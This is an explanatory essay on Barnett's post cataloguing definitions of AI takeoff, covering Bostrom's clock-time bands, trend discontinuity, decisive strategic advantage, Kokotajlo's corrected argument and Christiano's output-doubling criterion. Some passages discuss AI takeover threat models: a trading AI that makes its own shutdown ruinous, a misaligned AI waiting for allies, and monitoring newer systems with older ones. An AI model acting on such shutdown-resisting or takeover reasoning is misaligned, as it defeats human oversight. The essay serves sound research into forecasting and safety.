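# Barnett's "Distinguishing definitions of takeoff" and verbal disagreement about AI takeoff

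## What Barnett's post says and why he wrote it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest to overwhelming capability or influence. In the common picture, it starts at artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ends at superintelligence. As Tobias Baumann explains in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, AGI usually means AI that can perform any intellectual task that a human can, and superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at all of them. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page from the forum LessWrong, adds that the AI at the end is capable enough to control the fate of civilization.

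Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until some AI milestone. One person might expect AGI in three years and superintelligence thirty years after that, while another might expect AGI in forty years and superintelligence the following week. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now hold the first kind of view, expecting AGI soon but the transformation of the world much later.

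Speed matters for safety mostly because a slower takeoff would give governments time to react and regulate, and developers time to test each system before building a stronger one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds a technical reason. Researchers may need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe (GPT-5 to align GPT-6, in the post's example), and a sudden jump would prevent that. In one of Cotra's examples, a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, and the country in front can probably impose its will on everyone else. Slowing down also seems worthwhile to her if it gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives.

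### The argument Barnett inherited

Much of the vocabulary goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued about the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated live in June 2011, and MIRI published both exchanges in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world cannot control it. He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, with each improvement AI makes to AI helping to produce the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he credits the underlying thesis to I. J. Good, who held that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. Hanson doubted that any one project would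 get so far ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last, from gears to steam engines to railroads.

That quarrel was about how fast and also about how concentrated, and the words "hard" and "soft" had to serve for both.

### The post

Matthew Barnett (2020) published *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* on 13 February 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. When people argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff, he would ask them to say in measurable terms what they meant, and the answer would differ from what he had taken the words to mean. So he compiled the definitions he knew of, favouring those with clear specifications, and promised to keep updating the list for as long as he thought it useful.

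Barnett's own working definition of takeoff is very loose: "the dynamics of the world associated with the development of powerful artificial intelligence". It has no starting point, end point or unit of measurement. It could hardly have any, because the views he lists differ on all three, and one of them is that no takeoff will happen. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists the following views.

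| Entry | Who holds or proposed it | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff (foom) | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Whether one AI quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it |
| Hansonian "slow" takeoff | Robin Hanson | How unevenly AI capability grows across projects |
| Slow, moderate and fast takeoff | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Clock time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence |
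| Continuous (or gradual) takeoff | Barnett, adapting Katja Grace of AI Impacts | Whether progress stays close to what past progress would predict |
| "Paul slow takeoff" | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Whether world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one |
| No takeoff | Barnett's label; he names the philosopher William MacAskill as a sceptic of takeoff | Whether world economic growth ever becomes very fast |
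| Drexler's takeoff | Eric Drexler, engineer | Whether capability sits in one general system or in many specialised ones |
| Soft takeoff | Tobias Baumann | How quickly AI's share of economic activity rises |
| Event horizon | Yudkowsky's label, building on the writer Vernor Vinge | Whether present models of the future break down at some point |
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Whether capability follows a smooth exponential curve |
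| Individual or collective takeoff | Kaj Sotala, researcher | Whether one actor or many take off |
| Semihard takeoff | Ben Goertzel, AI researcher | Somewhere between soft and hard; Barnett gives no measure |

The entries differ in kind. Bostrom's and Christiano's include numbers, so an observer with the right data could tell which of their categories had come true. The event horizon is a claim about forecasting. Barnett calls it essentially the opposite of continuous takeoff and points out that safety plans that depend on continuity would fail if it were right. He admits that he can say almost nothing about semihard takeoff.

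Barnett reports that he was surprised by what other people meant by AI takeoff, and he sorts those meanings. He does not argue at length that the confusion stalls disputes about takeoff, and he gives no worked example of two people talking past each other. He also does not rank the definitions. He relays some objections, such as that the work required to align AI systems would be a better metric than clock time, though harder to measure, and then moves to the next definition. Decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world, appears only in a list of related phrases that "often come up".

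Barnett's testimony alone is thin evidence that the confusion was common. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, which grew out of a 2019 MIRI summer programme, offers some support, since it was motivated by frequent disagreements about slow and fast takeoff. But those disagreements may have been substantive rather than verbal. Barnett's list of definitions is better evidence, because it includes very different meanings of "slow". In Bostrom's sense, the word means decades or centuries, while the entry Barnett labels Hansonian "slow" describes a world economy that could double in a matter of months. A later post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, still urged people to drop the word.

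### Hanson's fast growth without a runaway project

Barnett warns that it is inaccurate to say Hanson expected AI capabilities to grow slowly. The reason is in a growth model that Hanson had worked out years before the debate, in *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001).

The model starts from a standard equation in which output depends on general technology, labour, computers and all other capital. Hanson then splits labour in two: human workers, and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost too much, nobody builds any, and the supply of labour grows only as fast as the human population. Once they become cheap enough, investors build them for as long as it pays, and labour becomes one more thing that gets cheaper as computers do. In steady growth, output rises each year at the rate

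$$g = \frac{a + \tilde{\alpha}h + \tilde{\gamma}p}{1 - \beta - \tilde{\gamma}}$$

Here $a$ is the growth rate of general technology, $h$ is that of the human population, and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights of the inputs in production are $\tilde{\alpha}$ for human labour, $\beta$ for ordinary capital, and $\tilde{\gamma}$ for everything whose price falls with computers. The arrival of machine labour moves the whole weight of labour from $\tilde{\alpha}$ to $\tilde{\gamma}$.

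Hanson uses parameters he considers conservative. Labour has a weight of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Before machine labour, the formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, the numerator is about five times as large and the denominator about half as large, so growth rises to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months. Raising the input weights by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months, while reserving some jobs for humans, because customers want a real person, lengthens it to 27 months.

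The calculation doesn't require one firm or one machine to pull ahead, since wages and returns come from ordinary competition across a whole economy. Hanson also says there is "no special date" on which someone invents machine intelligence, because computers take over more jobs as they slowly get cheaper and better. The switch is abrupt in the simplest version of the model, but Hanson reports that the results hold when he spreads it over a continuum of jobs. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was thus about locality, meaning whether the gains are concentrated in one place. A person could agree with Hanson about that and still expect the fastest economic growth in history.

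Barnett's summary is slightly narrower than Hanson's 2001 paper on one point. He says Hanson has in mind whole brain emulation, the computer simulation of a particular human brain. A later book by Hanson is about emulation, but the 2001 paper treats it as one possible route to machine intelligence, alongside ordinary AI research.

### Drexler's services

Drexler shares Hanson's doubts about a single dominant system, and bases his on how AI is designed. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI stays modular. For any set of diverse tasks, the model predicts that specialised systems that each do one task well will exist before a single system that does them all, and will be better at their own tasks. Hanson calls the opposite case "lumpy" AI, in which one agent outcompetes the collection of services.

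Drexler also uses the model to reject a yes-or-no view of self-improvement. Technology already helps people make better technology, so in a sense the world has been improving itself recursively for a long time. Barnett describes a continuum that runs from the entire world improving a system to a single system improving only itself, with almost no outside help. Yudkowsky's kind of hard takeoff is near the single-system end. As Barnett presents it, Drexler's entry has no speed threshold, and AI services could in principle improve over months or decades. The entry belongs in a list of takeoff definitions because it bears on whether one system could take off alone.

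### Baumann's share of the economy

Baumann objects to defining the start of takeoff as the arrival of human-level AI. AI has different strengths and weaknesses from people; machines were superhuman at chess and Go while they still lacked common sense. Baumann argues that by the time an AI has caught up in its weakest area and can match humans at every intellectual task, it will be far better than them at most. Human-level AI would then come at the end of the transition to powerful AI, rather than at the beginning as the usual definition assumes.

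Barnett proposes measuring the fraction of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, leaving out ordinary software and automation. The length of the takeoff could be the time this share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% would show whether the change is speeding up. He favors this measure mainly because it works whether AI turns out to be one machine or a diffuse process.

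Baumann then distinguishes three ways to measure time. Physical time is what a clock measures. Economic time adjusts for growth. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so a year of economic time is growth of about 3.5%, and 40 years is a quadrupling of output, however long that takes. Political time adjusts in the same way for how quickly the relative power of people, institutions and values shifts. Baumann finds it plausible that a takeoff would be quite fast in physical time and much slower in the other two. If output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's figures, 40 years of economic time would pass in three calendar years. One person could then call the transition fast and another call it slow without disagreeing about any event in it.

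The main weakness is that AI's contribution is hard to measure. Baumann concedes that it may be hard to separate from the human contribution in an interconnected economy, but he trusts intuition to do this reasonably well. He also notes that firms might leave capable AI unused, in which case one would have to estimate what it could do if deployed. A reader of Barnett's post worried that if AI becomes a cheap commodity, AI companies' profits will be a poor measure of its contribution. The reader suggested looking at which industries cut their prices because of AI, which would give at least a lower bound on the benefit to consumers.

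### First responses

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, commented that a summary of all the definitions would be only slightly shorter than the post. He instead named three main axes along which they vary. The first is locality, or whether one project far outpaces the rest of the world. The second is wall-clock time, which is Bostrom's measure. The third is the trend in economic output. Shah called it "no takeoff" if output keeps growing exponentially with a constant doubling time, even if someone builds a superintelligence. If the doubling time shrinks fairly smoothly, the takeoff is gradual or slow, and if the curve breaks, it is discontinuous or hard.

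The reduction makes the list much easier to use, but the third axis combines Barnett's continuous takeoff, which concerns the development of AI, with Christiano's, which concerns the world's output. The two could differ if AI advanced suddenly and the economy took years to adopt it. "Hard" also has two meanings, a runaway project on the first axis and a broken trend on the third.

Another reader wrote a longer list that added the shape of the takeoff curve and whether front runners become harder to overtake as they grow. An AI-generated abstract of Barnett's post in an online bibliography wrongly attributes some of these axes to Barnett.

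The most substantial objection came from a commenter who thought that "individual or collective" left out the case that matters most for safety, a multipolar takeoff in which many AI systems compete. The commenter contrasted this with a collective takeoff, in which many systems accelerate without competing, at least in the short term, and humanity benefits widely. In the multipolar case, competition drives rapid improvement, perhaps even among services like Drexler's, which have no goals of their own. If one system wins, it does so because its goals helped it win, and the commenter saw no reason to expect those goals to suit humanity. If none wins, the competitors keep putting resources into the contest until further expansion no longer benefits them, and little remains for anyone else. The commenter judged this plausible but offered no model, and much depends on whether people could enforce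 rules on the competitors. Still, the objection identifies a gap in the post's list of definitions, since two worlds could have equally many AI projects and equally fast growth but differ in whether the projects are fighting each other.

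## Definitions by clock time, by trend and by one project's lead

Many of the definitions Barnett collected are based on how much time passes, how far AI departs from its past trend, or how far one project gets ahead of the rest.

### Clock time

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the speed of takeoff by the time between a machine reaching roughly human level and reaching strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's notes on the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes a point in between called crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

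The bands matter because they leave different amounts of time for regulation and testing. In a takeoff lasting hours, hardly anyone outside the project can do anything. This is also the best argument for measuring takeoff in clock time, since legislatures and courts follow calendar schedules however quickly AI improves. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a more recent version of the argument, warning that questions such as the rights of digital beings would need answers far faster than human institutions normally work.

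Bostrom himself thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. He reasons from an equation that is true by definition:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort should rise when human-level AI attracts investment, and rise faster after crossover. Recalcitrance might fall, for instance because developers can buy more hardware.

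Grace doubted this argument. The step she found most controversial was that the extra effort either makes growth explosive by itself or means that crossover is close. To show how far off crossover could be, she imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom and Grace disagree here about what will happen, even if they use the same definition.

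Other writers use different time ranges. *AI Takeoff* counts anything from minutes to months as a hard takeoff. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, limits "hard" to minutes, hours or days and says a soft takeoff lasts "many months or years". A nine-month takeoff could therefore be moderate, hard or soft, depending on the definition.

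A bigger problem is deciding when takeoff begins. In *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, one participant objects that the phrase suggests a single scale of ability, with a threshold at which everything changes. Another replies that it is still useful in hypothetical discussions, for systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above humans across a broad range of abilities, but concedes that such systems may never exist if AI's abilities stay as uneven as Baumann described. In that case, takeoff as Bostrom defines it would have no start date from which to measure its length.

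Another way to measure takeoff is to count the tasks AI can do. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson focuses on the period between AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact and AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks. He considers this period a bigger crux than the one Bostrom measures. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Bostrom would start the clock only after the first three years.

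Critics have also questioned where Bostrom's takeoff ends. One pointed out that he uses "superintelligence" both for a strong kind and for a weaker kind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The critic thought the weaker threshold was too high to mark when an AI could start improving itself and too low to mark when it could dominate the world, while the stronger one seemed arbitrary. A commenter on Grace's notes doubted that the AI would need general intelligence. For example, a trading system might arrange its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful institutions. These are good objections to Bostrom's thresholds, but not to his use of clock time, which could equally measure the gap between an AI that matches an average engineer and one that could take over the world.

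The proposal to measure takeoff by how much alignment work gets done, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* mentions only in passing, challenges the use of clock time. If a takeoff lasts six months but AI systems do safety research at twenty times the human pace, ten years' worth of research fits into those months, and developers are much better placed than if humans had done all the work. But nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and research by AI helps only if people can tell whether to trust it. Faster research also does little to help a parliament that needs a year to pass a law.

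Sarma argues that takeoff speed refers to how quickly the AI's intelligence changes, not how quickly people see the world change. He thinks the word "explosion" misleads people into picturing massive disruption. He argues that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, since more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. That conclusion assumes that developers have already given the systems the right values, which most people who worry about takeoff doubt. But his distinction holds without that assumption, and it weakens Bostrom's reason for using clock time. If an AI took ten years to become superintelligent inside a laboratory, governments would have ten years to respond but might not see any change to respond to.

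### Departure from trend

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) uses Grace's own measure, which doesn't need a human-level starting point. It defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a metric has been rising by 10 points a year and one advance adds 50 points, the discontinuity is five years. In the page's real example, a record of chess programs' strength jumped in 2007 by a little more than five years' progress.

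Barnett inverted this to define continuous takeoff, in which powerful AI develops roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress. The definition has no fixed start or end, and its unit is years of earlier progress, so it does not measure speed. A metric that gains 1,000 points every year never has a discontinuity, while one that normally gains one point a decade has a fifty-year discontinuity if it suddenly gains five. Barnett's example of fast but continuous progress is AI image generation, which went from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018 through many small improvements.

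One advantage of this measure is that past technologies provide evidence of how often trends break, whereas nobody has observed a machine go from human level to superintelligence. AI Impacts found that discontinuities of more than about ten years were rare, with around five verified cases and several other likely ones. The count excludes metrics that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress.

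*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares three technologies to explain when trends break. Guns improved through many separate inventions, so their overall progress looked roughly continuous. Powered flight arrived suddenly, largely because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons did too, because a chain reaction needs several breakthroughs at once and a bomb with one part missing is mostly useless. AGI would be so valuable that neglect is an unlikely cause of a jump. A discontinuity would then have to resemble the nuclear case, with AI needing some final ingredient before it can improve itself effectively. Choosing a definition of takeoff won't settle whether such an ingredient exists.

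Continuity also affects which safety plans could work. Barnett argues that if each system is only slightly better than the last, developers can use older systems to monitor newer ones and fix failures as they appear, but if one system leaps ahead, they have to get its values right the first time. A commenter replied that small steps might not be enough, because if the usual way of building AI produces systems with the wrong values, one that is too weak to win alone could wait until there were many others like it.

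Some readers disliked the word "continuous" and preferred "gradual" or "incremental". In mathematics, a continuous curve has no jumps, but it can still be almost vertical. Consider

$$f(t) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-1000t}}$$

where $t$ is in years. The function is continuous everywhere, and it rises from 1 to 99 in a little over three days. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* therefore warns that the term does not have its mathematical meaning, since a continuous function could describe even a hard takeoff. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the point with Mount Everest. Each point on its face is about as high as the points a millimetre away, but you wouldn't want to ski down it.

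AI Impacts acknowledges that recursive self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but says it could look much like one to people living through it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth. One approaches infinity at a particular date, as $1/(T-t)$ does when $t$ approaches $T$. The other keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date, as $e^{t^2}$ does. The paper finds that the first kind is harder to achieve than recent economic modelling suggests. Either curve could be continuous in Barnett's sense if past progress had already been following it.

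That "if" is the definition's main weakness. Barnett points out that technology advanced much faster in the 1800s than in the 1700s, so anyone who extrapolated from the earlier century would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The break can disappear when the trend covers a longer period. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, and Astral Codex Ten presents the history of British output as "a nice smooth exponential curve".

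Suppose a metric reads 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 in successive years. Someone who expected the previous year's gain of 40 points to repeat will call the latest gain of 80 two years' progress in one, while someone who expected the metric to double each year will see nothing unusual. AI Impacts acknowledges using judgment to choose the extrapolation. People who want to settle a bet with this definition need to agree on the metric and the trend line before the data arrive.

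A takeoff can also be slow by trend but fast by clock time. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to using "slow" to mean smooth, since a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. It may be quicker because developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff they may not seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end.

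### One project's lead

Bostrom defines a project as having a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This depends on the project's power relative to everyone else's, not on any particular level of AI, and the project has the advantage once it could take over, whether or not it tries. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the threshold changes over time, since technology that could have enabled a project to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

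Such an advantage can be hard to identify even in hindsight. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated empires of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that these victories owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written several posts on takeoff, later answered that an AI could recruit local allies too. Another suggested example was the United States just after it built the atomic bomb, but a sceptic doubted that a few bombs would have defeated a Soviet Union that had survived the German invasion.

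The argument for defining takeoff by one project's lead is that it identifies who could end up in control. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this local-versus-global question. Many people have thought that the speed of takeoff largely determines the answer. According to AI Impacts, a decisive advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. In the 2014 discussion, Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

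In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued against that link. He assumed a soft takeoff, which he pictured as the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, about four months should be. Technology projects often have leads of that size today, and Kokotajlo thought that a project could keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries.

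In Kokotajlo's model, such a project would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. Every project can use public discoveries, but only the leader can use the leader's secrets, so it has more to work with than any rival. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world. One commenter thought he had underestimated how much secrecy would hold a project back. The commenter argued that AI projects need computing hardware, energy and other people's private innovations, and that a project that refuses to trade will fall behind those that do.

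Kokotajlo later found a different mistake and wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 50 ideas a year, so the leader is two years ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the rival gains 500 ideas a year, and the leader's 100 ideas give it a lead of only ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

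If every project relied entirely on its own ideas, the leader could stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

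Kokotajlo's original argument included the fact that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but left out that it also shortens the lead the project has. Faster progress could still help the leader if research sped up and spying did not, because more secrets would then stay secret. Kokotajlo accepted that this would have some effect, but was unsure whether it would be enough.

Under the correction, a decisive advantage is less likely in a soft takeoff but still possible. Kokotajlo still thought one would probably follow if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, though he did not expect this of a company. Barnett gave the historical precedent of countries with rifles conquering countries without them, although rifles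 themselves had improved gradually. Hanson expected the reverse combination, fast growth without a dominant project.

Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has separate columns for discontinuity and decisive advantage, and lists Kokotajlo as expecting a decisive advantage without a discontinuity. A note on the page describes this combination as a little unstable, because a project able to dominate the world could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. Even then, the advantage would come first, so anyone watching only for a break in the trend would notice too late.

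A catastrophe might not require a decisive advantage. For example, an AI could destroy civilization and itself in the same attack without ever being able to rule the world. Kokotajlo has since shifted his attention to points of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome, even if no single project or AI can take over yet.

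## Christiano's economic definition and the objections to it

Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the four-year doubling does not come first. Christiano expects the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

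Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. The criterion therefore separates worlds that grow very quickly for some years from worlds that skip that stage.

The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Suppose output stays at 100 for three years and jumps to 200 in the fourth. Output has doubled in one year, but also over the four years that include the jump. If overlapping intervals counted, every growing economy that doubled in a year would have a slow takeoff. One reader of the essay first understood the definition this way and thought slow takeoff was true by definition. Because the intervals must be separate, the example is a fast takeoff.

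A world where output never doubles within a year fits neither category, because there is no first one-year doubling for a four-year doubling to precede. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff" and suggests, as a rough threshold, that annual growth never exceeds about 30%. Barnett thought expecting no takeoff could be reasonable, because economic growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet. Someone with this view can still expect superintelligence, as long as they don't expect it to make the economy grow that fast.

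The 30% threshold leaves some growth paths unclassified. With Hanson's conservative parameters, output doubles every 18 months once machine labour arrives. Such a world never doubles its output in a year, so it has neither a slow nor a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, but it grows too quickly to count as Barnett's "no takeoff".

### Why Christiano chose output

Christiano thinks extremely powerful AI would make economic output grow much faster, and that output is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He expects merely very powerful AI to come first, enough for perhaps 50% growth a year but not 100%. He expects the gap between the two to last years rather than months or decades.

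Part of his argument is that if a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the economy. Investors would have had a strong incentive to fund the weaker system first, because it would have brought them six months of enormous profits.

Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Safety plans would then have to work in a world already in upheaval. If takeoff is fast, the world might look much as it did in 2018 until one project is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

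When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky called this use of "sooner" disingenuous. The impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect both to come later in calendar time. For example, one person might expect superintelligence in 2030 with no economic boom beforehand, while another expects a boom from 2036 and superintelligence in 2041. The second person expects more impact before superintelligence, but none before 2036. The complaint about the slogan is fair, but it does not apply to the criterion itself.

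### Historical precedents

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks whether the world economy has ever had a fast takeoff on a longer timescale. It looks for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long.

There are two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 BC to 4000 BC, although it had apparently never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years. The second case, which roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture, is less certain because the records are so sparse. Before 10,000 BC, output had grown so slowly that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

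A third case narrowly fails to qualify. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200. The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, so it was slow by this standard.

These findings depend on estimates of prehistoric output and on data points centuries or millennia apart. They show that a fast takeoff might not be unprecedented, but not how likely one is. Christiano said he had meant to set the threshold faster than any historical precedent, and accepted that it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

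### A worked example

A critic of the definition argued that AI could improve gradually and still produce a "fast" takeoff. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, it can grow very quickly for years without much effect on total output. By the time the effect is obvious, AI may be close to taking over the economy.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows the model's results if human output grows by 3% a year. Year 0 is when AI output matches human output, and both equal 1 at that point. The last column shows the results if AI output quadruples each year instead.

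| Year | Human output | Total if AI output triples | Total if AI output quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| −3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| −2 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| −1 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts almost exactly at year 0. Total output rises from 0.90 to 2.00, or about 2.2-fold, in the four years before that, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. It would not feel slow to most people, because annual growth rises from about 11% in the year ending at year −2 to 24%, 53% and 102% in the next three years.

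To find when the first one-year doubling starts for other growth rates, let $h$ be human output, $a$ AI output, and $k$ the number by which AI output multiplies each year. The doubling starts when

$$1.03h + ka = 2(h + a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{0.97}{k-2}\,h$$

If $k$ is 3, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 97% of human output. If $k$ is 4, it begins when AI output is 48.5% of human output, about six months before year 0. Total output has risen about 1.67-fold in the previous four years, which is less than a doubling, so takeoff is fast. The faster AI output grows, the less it has added to the economy by the time the first one-year doubling begins. The label changes from slow to fast when $k$ is about 3.2.

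Near that point, the label depends on small details. With quadrupling, someone using only the table's annual totals would see output rise from 0.89 to 2.00 before it first doubled from one row to the next, and would call the takeoff slow. And if human output didn't grow, even with tripling, total output would rise only 1.98-fold over the four years, just short of doubling.

Christiano thought that the real takeoff would probably be slower than in this model, mainly because humans and AI are complements, meaning that they produce more together than the sum of what they could produce apart. AI that can do only short tasks, for example, is worth much more alongside people who can plan long ones. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this limitation alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

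A commenter disagreed, expecting complementarity to be low enough to ignore. Under Amdahl's law, which the commenter cited, the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole can go. People who remain in a process may therefore slow it so much that companies prefer to automate all of it. This disagreement is about production, and the commenter said that changing their mind on it would make a slow takeoff seem likely.

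Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow also depends on how one values AI's work, especially its work on AI research. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by other plausible ones. If AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, he thought takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one values investors' speculative bets on AI.

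Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30% when he wrote the essay, and later raised it to 40–50%. But almost all of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and his probability for a much more abrupt change fell below 10%. So he came to think the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky expected was less likely, even though he had raised his overall probability of a fast one.

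### Yudkowsky's ordinary growth and sudden end

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until, without warning, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to call this a fast takeoff if an AI consuming the solar system counts as a doubling of world output. If only human economic activity counts, output never doubles in a year, so this scenario is classed as "no takeoff".

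He thought Christiano's essay relied on the mistaken intuition that a system with 95% of a later system's technology should have at least 10% of its impact. For example, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 more and grows if it leads to 1.001, so a tiny technical improvement can have a very large effect.

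Yudkowsky's favourite example was the evolution of humans. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so easy gains in that ability remained. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, and should find such gains as they go. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that a modest change to a brain can produce very general intelligence.

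Astral Codex Ten scales the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans to the history of AI and gets about one year. Since a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, that would be a fast takeoff, although the post calls the comparison very forced. Christiano's answer makes the evolutionary case a poor guide to AI development, but it doesn't show that this development will be smooth.

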